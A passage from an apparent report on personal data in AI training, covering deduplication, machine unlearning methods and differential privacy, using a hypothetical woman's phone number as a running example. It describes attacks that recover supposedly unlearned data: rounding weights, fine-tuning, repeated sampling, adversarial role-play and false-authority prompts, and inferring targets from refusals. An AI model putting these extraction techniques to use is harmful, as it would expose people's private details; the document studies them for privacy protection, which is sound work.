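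In their 2022 study of repetition, Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduced memorisation to about a third for passages repeated up to 35 times, but had no clear benefit for those repeated more than about 400 times. They thought imperfect deduplication might explain this, since a program can miss a few slightly altered copies of a very common text, and those are enough for a model to memorise it.

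The benefit of removing duplicates also varies for image generators. OpenAI generated pictures from 50,000 captions in DALL·E 2's training data and found a few hundred copies of training images. It then removed about a quarter of the images as duplicates and trained a new model, which produced no copies in the same test (Nichol, 2022, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*). In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues found a smaller effect with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures. Removing about 5,300 near-duplicates reduced the number of training images they could extract from 1,280 to 986, or by 23 per cent. Training on such a small set involves many passes through the data, which probably explains much of the difference.

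More recent tests suggest that inexact copies of a passage also strengthen a model's memorisation of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, planted altered copies of the same passage in training data. Some contributed up to 80 per cent as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They also found that altered copies are common in real training data, even after deduplication.

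Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found something similar with email addresses. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real addresses from the Enron emails, each only once. Some addresses that could not be extracted soon after the model trained on them became extractable after it had also trained on other people's addresses. When they removed later text that contained the same names and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of 177 such addresses could still be extracted. Deduplication would not have removed that text, because no address appeared twice.

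### A phone number in five texts

Marit's number shows how this matters in practice. Suppose that a training set contains these five texts:

| Text | How the number appears | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Marit's post about knee exercises | In her signature | Number stays |
| A reply that quotes the whole post | In the quoted signature | Quoted post removed |
| Marit's post about running shoes | In her signature | Number stays |
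| A running club's website | "Sports injuries: Marit, 07700 900142" | Number stays |
| A parish newsletter | "To book, ring Marit Oldroyd on 07700 900142" | Number stays |

Exact-substring matching finds the quoted post, because it repeats well over 50 tokens. It misses the signature in the post about running shoes, because a name, a clinic, an email address and a phone number come to only about 35 tokens. Near-duplicate matching also misses the signature. If each post has 200 tokens and the posts have only those 35 in common, they share 31 of their 361 distinct five-token sequences, so J is 0.09.

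The number therefore appears four times after deduplication instead of five. If Marit wrote 300 posts on 300 subjects, the model would still be trained on nearly all the copies of her name followed by the same 11 digits. She would be better protected if her clinic added a long confidentiality notice to every email, because the signature and notice together would exceed 50 tokens and the program would remove them as a repeated passage.

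Lowering the limit to ten tokens would catch the signature, but would also delete common phrases, song titles and standard legal wording from millions of pages. A better solution is to combine the two approaches by using a pattern filter to find everything that looks like a phone number, then counting how often each number appears and masking those that recur. The developer would then have to exempt helplines and company switchboards, which recur more often than personal mobile numbers.

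### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Some evidence suggests that removing data can increase the privacy risk for people whose data stays. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and identified the 5,000 training pictures most vulnerable to membership inference. When they removed these pictures and trained again, some of the remaining pictures that had been safe became vulnerable.

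This is probably because whether a model memorises an example depends on what else is in the training set. A picture of a frog on a blue plate may be unremarkable when the set includes several odd pictures of frogs. If those are removed, it becomes the oddest frog picture left, and the model has to learn it individually.

Borkar and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. They gave their fine-tuned model 25,000 prompts, removed from the training data every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts then produced addresses that had not appeared before. Removing a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To rule out chance, they also retrained the model five times without removing anything, and these models revealed fewer new addresses.

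The newly exposed addresses were already close to being extractable from the first model, which assigned them a higher probability than addresses that were never extracted. After four rounds of removal and retraining, the 25,000 prompts produced no more addresses, although different prompts might have.

A developer that tested its model before an erasure request should therefore test it again after retraining. If Marit's data is removed, the retrained model may output a colleague's address that the earlier model did not. This is a poor reason to refuse Marit's request, because the developer would be keeping her data in the model to protect someone else's.

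The same study provides good evidence for collecting less personal data. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Adding the remaining addresses to the smallest training set also made those already there up to about seven and a half times as likely to be extracted. These results come from small models and one kind of personal data, and the increase was smaller when the model always chose its most likely next token.

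### Does a good model have to memorise?

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a more basic reason to doubt that developers can remove memorisation without losing accuracy. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases. A collection of animal photographs may have thousands of dogs but only one picture of a particular rare bird. A learning program cannot determine whether that picture is mislabelled or a useful example of something that will appear again. If it ignores every such picture, it will misclassify the rare animals that do appear again.

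Suppose that m examples in the training set are each the only one of their kind, and that each of these kinds makes up, on average, a share τ of the cases the model will meet later. Feldman shows that a model that fails to fit those examples makes additional errors of about:

m · τ

If a training set of one million has 200,000 such examples, and each kind accounts for one in every two million future cases, not memorising them raises the error rate by 200,000 / 2,000,000, or 10 percentage points. If each kind accounts for only one in 100 million future cases, the rise is 0.2 points. The increase in errors therefore depends on how often rare cases come up again.

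Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied memorisation in image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measured how strongly a picture was memorised by how much more likely a model was to label it correctly if it had been trained on that picture. Removing the most memorised pictures reduced accuracy on new pictures more than removing the same number at random.

In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021), Gavin Brown, Feldman and colleagues prove that a model cannot always memorise the useful part of an example and discard the rest. For some learning problems, any sufficiently accurate model has to encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including information that turns out to be irrelevant to the task. People who reject the liability argument can cite this result, because it means that a model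 may have to contain some personal data to work well.

But it is a weak argument for keeping Marit's phone number. In these proofs, the model has to memorise irrelevant details because nothing marks them as irrelevant in advance. A person can mark phone numbers as irrelevant. Marit's number is the right answer only to questions about how to reach Marit, and a developer can decide that its model should not answer those from memory. If a filter masks the number before training, the model has no digits to memorise.

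The argument is much stronger for details that are both useful and identifying. For example, a patient with a rare disease might post the only description of its first symptoms in the training data. Memorising it may help the model recognise the disease in somebody else. Masking her name would not make the description less useful, but her doctor or neighbours may still recognise her from the symptoms, and masking those would remove the information that helps the model recognise the disease.

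### What filtering costs in capability

Deduplication doesn't seem to hurt model performance. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models trained on deduplicated text needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. Human judges also slightly preferred pictures from the DALL·E 2 model trained without duplicates. A model learns little from a page it has already been trained on many times, so removing the copies leaves more of the training for new material.

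Blurring faces barely reduced performance in the one large test available. The CommonPool curators trained models to match pictures with captions, using images with and without blurred faces, and found similar results on their benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test skills that don't involve faces, so blurring might reduce performance more in a system that has to read people's expressions.

Scrubbing text did clearer harm in the court-case experiment. Lukas and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9 for the ordinary model and 16 for the one trained on scrubbed text. A perplexity of 9 means that the next token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 9 equally likely tokens. Much of the difference comes from names, which a scrubbed model cannot be expected to predict. When Lukas and colleagues masked the personal details that the ordinary model generated, its perplexity was 14. The gap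 between 14 and 16 is a closer measure of the damage that scrubbing did to the rest of the model's predictions.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without data from websites that opted out of AI crawling. As of January 2025, leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Performance could fall further as more websites opt out.

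Larger models can also work under these restrictions. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their developers excluded content from websites that objected to its use, even from copies of the web made before the objection, and filtered out personal details. They also changed the training objective to discourage word-for-word copying. The models performed about as well as other fully open models of the time, so the combined loss in performance was modest, though the comparison cannot separate the filters' effect from that of other differences between the models.

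## Does unlearning remove the data?

Unlearning usually removes the data only in part. The common methods make a model less likely to reveal the chosen data in response to an ordinary question, but researchers have recovered much of it by rewording the question, asking repeatedly, compressing the model or training it a little further. Newer methods resist some of these attacks. A developer that has to prove erasure still has no good substitute for retraining without the data.

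### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning aims to turn a trained model into the one the developer would have had without certain training data. Researchers call that data the forget set and the rest the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, therefore define exact unlearning in terms of probabilities. If U is the unlearned model and R is a model retrained on the retain set alone, then for every group S of possible models:

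Pr[U ∈ S] = Pr[R ∈ S]

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. One common version requires:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with U and R swapped. Suppose S contains every model that recites Marit Oldroyd's mobile number in response to a certain prompt, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. If retraining would produce such a model 1 per cent of the time, unlearning may do so at most 1.1 per cent of the time. The methods that are practical for developers to use on LLMs generally lack this guarantee.

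The simplest exact method is to retrain the whole model without the data. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes this cheaper. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from a copy saved before training reached that document. Retraining GPT-J would cost about $30,000 in computing, so retraining on one part in 20 would cost at most about $1,500.

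SISA suits LLMs badly, because each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text and the developer has to run all of them for every answer. It also works best for people whose data is in one place. If the developer divided Marit's 300 mailing-list posts among the 20 parts at random, the chance that a given part contained none of them would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million, so removing her posts would almost certainly mean retraining all 20 models. Keeping her posts together would avoid this, but only if the developer recognised them all before training, including the copies in other people's replies.

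Even exact unlearning does not guarantee that a model will stop revealing someone's personal data. If the developer removes Marit's posts but keeps the parish newsletter that prints her number, a retrained model may still reproduce the number. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since they hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use whatever the remaining data supports. Retraining can also expose someone else's details, as in the onion effect.

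### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Most approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, shifting the parameters in the direction that makes the loss larger. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, describe the usual objective, which also protects the retained data. In simplified notation, the method minimises:

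−L(forget set) + λ · L(retain set)

L is the average loss, and λ sets how much the retained data counts. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the first term keeps rewarding damage to the model even after it stops producing the data. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried gradient ascent without the second term on a model trained on BBC news. The model scored zero on questions about both the articles it should have forgotten and those it should have kept.

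Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes less hard as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that answer is:

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

β is a constant, often 0.1. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of the push is:

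2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. Suppose the original model had a 1 in 12 chance of reciting Marit's 11-digit number. Once that chance has fallen to that of guessing the number at random, r is about 10⁻¹⁰ and NPO pushes at 18 per cent of its initial strength. Gradient ascent still pushes at full strength and soon makes her number less likely than a random one. There would be no reason to expect this in a model that had never trained on her posts.

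### How TOFU and MUSE score forgetting

Researchers usually test unlearning on data they have added to a model by fine-tuning. This makes it practical to train a second model without the forget set (the data to be unlearned) for comparison.

The benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The model learns about all of them and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20. For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates the ratio between the probability the model assigns to wrong answers and the probability it assigns to a reworded right one. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A score near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the two models. A separate score for retained ability is the harmonic mean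 of results on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so one very bad result pulls the whole score down.

A high forget quality can be weak evidence that the data was removed. When a model has to forget two authors, the test uses only 40 questions, so it reliably detects only large differences between the models. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the share of ratios below some value has to differ between the two models by about 30 percentage points. Scores also vary greatly between studies. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget quality of 0.94 for NPO when a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had to forget 20 authors, while *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.00 for the same task.

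MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe its main measures in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. To test verbatim memorisation, MUSE gives the model the start of a passage it was meant to forget and measures how many words of its continuation match the original. To test knowledge, it measures how many words of the model's answers to questions match the correct answers. It also checks whether membership inference works better or worse on the unlearned model than on a retrained one. To test retained ability, it uses questions about material the model should still know.

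Lower scores are better on the verbatim and knowledge measures, so a model that refuses every question about the forgotten articles gets a perfect score. A model that had never trained on those articles would still answer some of the questions correctly, from general knowledge or by luck.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues object to calling both of these results "unlearning". They would keep the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged by comparison with a retrained model. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as "suppression" because these methods lower the probability of certain outputs. They would also use other names for teaching a model to refuse, scrambling its internal representations or replacing one fact with another.

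They object mainly to the evidence. TOFU compared unlearned models with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, but several later papers used its questions without that comparison and counted any failure to give the right answer as success. This rewards methods that merely stop a model from answering. Papers that present their work as a way to comply with deletion requests may therefore offer little evidence about whether the data was deleted.

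One reply is that nobody can retrain a leading model each time a researcher wants a comparison. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before it trained on the data, and stating what it can and cannot show. Others would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues think this is a reasonable compromise if researchers have to provide the kind of evidence that matches the qualifier they use. The wording also matters outside research, since Marit would probably take "we have unlearned your number" to mean that the number is gone.

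### Rounding the parameters

Developers often store parameters at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. This is called quantisation, and it can undo unlearning. A simple version rounds each parameter w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Quantisation, which rounds a model's parameters so they can be stored in fewer bits, can erase the changes made by unlearning. According to *QUAIL* (2026), a change smaller than half a rounding step has a good chance of vanishing. For example, if the largest parameter in a group is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.1. If unlearning changes another parameter in the group from 0.32 to 0.33, the change disappears because both values round to 0.3. At 8 bits the step is only 0.00625, so the two values stay distinct.

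Unlearning tends to make small changes because large ones damage the rest of the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and Zhang and colleagues note that the peak rate in the MUSE benchmark was 30 times smaller than the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. They tested unlearning methods that protect retained knowledge and found that models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits raised this to 83 per cent.

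Wang and colleagues found a smaller but similar effect in September 2026, with an average rise from about 13 to 54 per cent on the BBC articles. They also proposed a defence, which imitates rounding during unlearning and changes only the layers that matter most for the forgotten data. These are their scores for gradient ascent with a term that protects retained data:

| Version of the model | Verbatim copying of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
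|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, full precision | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| Unlearned, then rounded to 4 bits | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned with the defence, then rounded to 4 bits | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

Rounding also improved the model's knowledge of the retained articles, which suggests that it reversed the unlearning as a whole, including its side effects. The defence brought knowledge of the forgotten articles back down but barely reduced verbatim copying. That is a bad sign for removing phone numbers, which are useful only if the model reproduces them exactly.

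A company that hosts its own model can round the parameters and then test the version it will offer to customers. Anyone can round an open-weight model's parameters, often to fit the model on a laptop, and could bring back Marit's number without knowing that anybody had tried to remove it.

### Relearning from other data

A little more training can also restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) considers an attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model on related material. If two keywords were closely linked in the original training data, retraining the model on one may bring back the other. For example, an attacker could train a model on the public page about Marit's clinic to try to recover her mobile number.

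*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that excludes it. A model retrained without that content should not do this, because it has nothing to recover, so giving both models the same extra training is a good way to detect whether any of it remains in the unlearned one. The paper attributes the recovery to syntax. If sentence structure matters that much, a clinic that fine-tuned the model on other employees' email signatures might accidentally make Marit's recoverable. Borkar and colleagues saw a similar effect without unlearning, when training on some people's addresses made other people's extractable.

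Protection against one kind of recovery can make another easier. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports tests on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored part of their accuracy, though they stayed well below the original model. Models with the paper's own protection generally regained more accuracy than those without it.

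### Asking many times

Most benchmarks have the model choose its most probable token at every step, so they check only one answer to each question. But a chatbot's answers vary, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens over k attempts:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

S is the leakage score of one answer, and E means the average over many repetitions. In their TOFU test, S was 1 if the answer implied the correct fact and 0 if it did not, so leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers gives the fact away. They generated 200 answers per question from versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

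| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| After RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The 74.5 per cent for NPO is only 12.3 percentage points above the 62.2 per cent for a model that never trained on the authors in question, so many of the "leaks" must be lucky guesses. In another test, the models had to give the number that would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave the right number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

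The gap between the original and retrained models is a fairer measure of what NPO could have removed. NPO closed 69 per cent of that gap for a single answer and 53 per cent for 128 answers. It therefore reduces leakage in casual use, especially to someone who asks only once. The results in the rounding table support this, because the unlearned model copied nothing verbatim until it was compressed.

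Guessing would matter much less for Marit's mobile number, because a retrained model would almost never produce all 11 digits by luck. If an unlearned model produced them even once in 1,000 attempts, it would almost certainly still contain the number.

How a chatbot picks tokens also affects the risk. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the TOFU models to the few most probable tokens at each step, leakage hardly rose with the number of attempts. A company that hosts a model can impose this setting, but the answers will be less varied.

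### The Microsoft and UMass result

eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (1 December 2026) reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests. The figure comes from the August 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

The "forgotten" facts were the answers to 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on all 200 authors, then used four methods to remove these two. A second model wrote hostile prompts in eight styles, such as role play and false claims of authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the right answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful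 attack.

The attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time before unlearning, 72.8 per cent after NPO, and 84.3 per cent after RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal representations. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had a nearly perfect forget quality of 0.999, yet the attacks still succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time.

These rates probably overstate how much the unlearning left behind. In the paper's main example, the model reveals that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname, and another question asks for his gender, which is also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues compared the attacked models with the original, not with a model that had never trained on the two authors, so they cannot tell recovered data from guesses. The judge also made mistakes. It counted a reply as a leak when the model said Al-Kuwaiti's parents were an architect and a journalist,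 although the right answer was a florist and a game developer. A human reviewer checked ten decisions and disagreed with three, including one in which the judge had missed a leak.

However, guessing cannot explain every answer, and some facts were clearly still in the models. One unlearned model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award. Another repeated, almost word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of Abilov's parents had influenced his writing.

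The study also put the 40 questions to the models in seven other languages, without any hostile wording. Only 2.95 per cent of 1,116 answers leaked. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros are weak evidence that translation is harmless, because the scoring counted words shared with the reference answer and may miss a correct reply in another script.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

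Some methods train a model to refuse questions about the data it is supposed to forget. If a chatbot discusses the injuries of a dozen footballers but declines to discuss one player's knee, the refusal suggests that there was information about it to hide.

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested an attack that uses this clue. The attacker saw only the text of the model's replies and had a collection of questions that the model had not unlearned. The attacker looked for unusual refusals, used them to work out which names the developer had targeted, and then reconstructed the questions the model had learned to refuse. The attack identified the targets with 100 per cent accuracy and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the questions, in tests with three unlearning methods, three models and three benchmarks.

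The questions in these benchmarks are unusually repetitive, which made reconstruction easier. One benchmark has 827 prompts built from 18 patterns. Real deletion requests would be more varied, and an attacker might not have a similar set of retained questions. But an attacker may not need the exact question. If a medical chatbot refuses to discuss one named patient in connection with HIV, the refusal alone could disclose the diagnosis, so poorly done unlearning could leave that patient worse off than no unlearning at all.

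### Methods built to resist recovery

TULIP tries to interfere with an answer before the model has computed it. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Kim and colleagues took this list from a model that had learned about the forgotten authors and inserted it into a model that had not. On its own, the second model predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in the forgotten answers. With the list from a late enough layer, it predicted all of them. The first model had therefore already computed the answer by that layer, and the remaining layers only turned it into words.

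The layer at which this happens varies from one token to the next, so TULIP estimates it separately for each. It then changes the model to reduce:

cos²(h, w)

Here h is the list of numbers at that layer, and w is the direction that leads the model to produce the forgotten token. At zero, h no longer points towards the answer.

TULIP's forget quality was 0.89 after an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had unlearned ten authors, compared with 0.24 for NPO. Its score was 0.81 for reworded questions and 0.92 after rounding to 8 bits, but only 0.30 after rounding to 4 bits. TULIP often produces a plausible wrong answer instead of a refusal, so it leaves fewer of the clues that Au and colleagues exploited. When asked to identify an author whose name was Hina Ameen, the model gave the made-up name Anaya Jehangir, as the retrained model had. This is risky with real people, because a model that had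 unlearned Marit's number might confidently give out a stranger's.

RULE, in the bottom row of the earlier table, repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set. It held leakage to 4.1 per cent over 128 attempts, far below the retrained model's 62.2 per cent, so it also suppresses facts that a model could have guessed. This helps keep a secret, but it does not meet Yoon and colleagues' definition of unlearning. RULE did much worse on the news articles, where its average leakage score reached 0.50 out of 1 after only 16 attempts.

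Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that blocking a narrow set of answers lets paraphrases through, while blocking a broad set removes answers that the retained data supports. If a model retrained without the forget set would give the blocked answers a combined probability of 40 per cent, and the block allows them 5 per cent, the unlearned model differs from the retrained one by at least 35 percentage points on that question. Their alternative, EASE, estimates how much the forget set raised the probability of each answer and subtracts that amount when the model replies. On questions that mixed forgotten and retained information, it leaked 22.2 per cent less than an earlier method of the same type. But EASE does not change the model's parameters, so it offers no protection against someone who has a copy of the model.

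### Is it enough for the model not to answer?

For a hosted chatbot, keeping personal data out of the output may be enough. Yoon and colleagues accept that in many products the main danger is that users will see the data, and that preventing this is often sufficient when the goal is only to control output. Marit wants strangers to stop getting her number, and if that happens, she may not care whether the parameters still contain it.

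Keeping the parameters private also rules out some of the attacks. Outsiders cannot round the parameters, and they can retrain the model only if the company offers fine-tuning as a service. The company can choose safer sampling settings and repeat its tests after each update.

Attackers can still use hostile prompts, repeat questions and search for unusual refusals, because these attacks need only an ordinary chat window or similar access. So unlearning alone is not a dependable defence against a determined attacker on a hosted model, and it is weaker still on an open-weight model. RULE and TULIP suggest that this could improve, but a method has to withstand all of these attacks at once.

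Most of these experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters that had learned the data in fine-tuning. Marit's number would have entered a far larger model during its main training, through hundreds of posts. We cannot tell from these results whether the number would be easier or harder to remove.

### Could unlearning prove erasure to a regulator?

If Marit exercises her right to erasure, the developer can offer evidence that it removed her data by documenting how it made the new model or by testing what the model does.

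If the developer retrained the model, records of the training data can show that her posts were absent, without anyone having to interpret the parameters. With approximate unlearning, the records show only that the developer ran a procedure, and the experiments above give a regulator good reason to doubt that it worked.

Tests can show that unlearning failed more easily than they can show that it worked. Suppose a regulator sends the same prompt 3,000 times and never sees Marit's number. If the model produced the number once in 1,000 attempts on average, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But at a rate just below that, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a more than 60 per cent chance of getting the number. Checking the probability the model assigns to each digit is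 more sensitive, but it too covers only the prompts that the developer thinks to try.

Xu and colleagues say that a developer who claims a model has unlearned data should set pass marks in advance, then show that little of the data's influence remains, that the model still works and that unrelated knowledge has not changed. The developer should also repeat the tests under different attacks and at later dates. The claim is ruled out if any check fails and unsupported if any is missing.

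The check on unrelated knowledge matters because deleting data about one person or company can harm others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that a model may represent two people or companies in overlapping ways even if they have no obvious connection, so removing one can make the model wrong about the other. Someone could exploit this by filing legitimate requests about names chosen to reduce the model's accuracy about a rival. A standard test would miss the damage because it covers only the names in the request. Li and colleagues developed a defence that restored most of the lost knowledge while keeping the requested names suppressed.

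A regulator needs stronger proof that data has been erased than that a model is anonymous. Under the EDPB's test for an anonymous model, evidence that the model resists a wide range of attacks would help. The ICO does not accept output filtering as deletion, and it could object to corrections like EASE for the same reason, since they leave the parameters unchanged. NPO does change the parameters, but it is hard to present as erasure when rounding them can bring the data back.

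The developer also has to look for copies of the data outside the model. Xu and colleagues note that the same information may survive in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, and that a chatbot can retrieve it from there even after successful unlearning.

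## Do differential privacy and output filters protect better?

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that the practical unlearning methods lack, and the guarantee still holds after a developer publishes the model. But it protects a single passage much better than it protects a person whose details appear in many passages, and models trained this way get more facts wrong. Output filters cost far less and stop a lot of accidental copying, but paraphrases get past them and they offer no protection once someone downloads the model.

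### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, d a set of training data, and d′ the same set with one example added or removed. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every group S of possible results:

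Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one example can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small extra probability that this limit fails. If both are zero, the example has no effect, so the model learns nothing from it. The value of δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of examples, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen example in full could count as differentially private.

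Approximate unlearning applies the same inequality to data that someone has asked the developer to remove. Differential privacy applies it to every example in advance, so the developer doesn't need to know who will object later.

If ε is 2 and δ is 0, one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the 07, so a model that was never trained on Marit Oldroyd's number would guess it about once in a billion attempts. If one training example contains the number, private training limits that chance to at most about 7.4 in a billion.

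S can be any group of models, including all those that would reveal the number after 1,000 attempts, after rounding to 4 bits or after fine-tuning on other data. The attacks that defeated unlearning therefore cannot break this limit. Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the training procedure and may control the rest of the training data.

### How private training works

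In ordinary training, one unusual example can push the parameters a long way. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the method that Abadi and colleagues developed, limits that push and hides what remains of it. Each training step works like this:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient (the slope of the loss) separately for each example.
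3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise and divide by the batch size, L.
5. Update the parameters and record how much privacy the step has spent.

In symbols, with g for one example's gradient:

clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/L) · (Σ clip(g) + noise)

The noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of σ · C. If C is 1 and the gradient for Marit's post has length 5, clipping divides it by 5. Her post can then shift the sum by at most 1, and if σ is 0.6, the noise often shifts a single parameter's total by a similar amount. The model still learns grammar because many examples push in the same direction, and the noise does not grow with batch size. Private training therefore works best with very large batches.

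A program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss during training. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training for four times as long about doubles ε. The ε that can be guaranteed also depends on the proof. For a run of 10,000 steps, each using 1 per cent of the data, the best earlier method of accounting gave an ε of 9.34, which allows one training example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 11,400. Abadi and colleagues proved an ε of 1.26, a factor of about 3.5, with the same noise.

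### A passage or a person?

If the same detail appears in k examples, the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε at 2 and Marit's number in ten examples, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The upper limit on the chance of the model reciting her number rises from 7.4 in a billion to nearly one in two, which guarantees almost nothing, though the model may leak much less than this in practice.

The protection therefore depends on what the developer counts as one example. Google's VaultGemma, a language model released in September 2025, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Marit's 300 posts would be spread over many of these. A developer could instead treat all her posts as one unit and clip their combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that protecting users would be better where data clearly maps to them. A messaging app records who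 wrote each message, but web text has no such labels. Even a perfect list of authors would not connect Marit to the parish newsletter that prints her number, because someone else wrote it.

Researchers have mostly protected whole users in language models only at small scale. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), they did so for Enron emails with a 355-million-parameter model, but trained only its last two layers and output stage privately because their chips lacked the memory for more.

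Deduplication helps by reducing k. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) even calls private training effective only on deduplicated data. But a developer who deduplicates the data first cannot simply quote the ε from training, because one example may determine whether deduplication removes others.

The researchers demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 by planting 256 pictures that each resembled a target picture. Including or leaving out the target then changed 256 of the pictures left after deduplication, but the calculation of ε assumed a change of one. The true ε for the whole process was at least 7.5 when the calculation gave 1, at least 17 when it gave 1.5, and at least 22 when it gave 3. The attack requires someone to plant data, and the paper still recommends deduplication because duplicates are the greater risk.

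### Does VaultGemma memorise anything?

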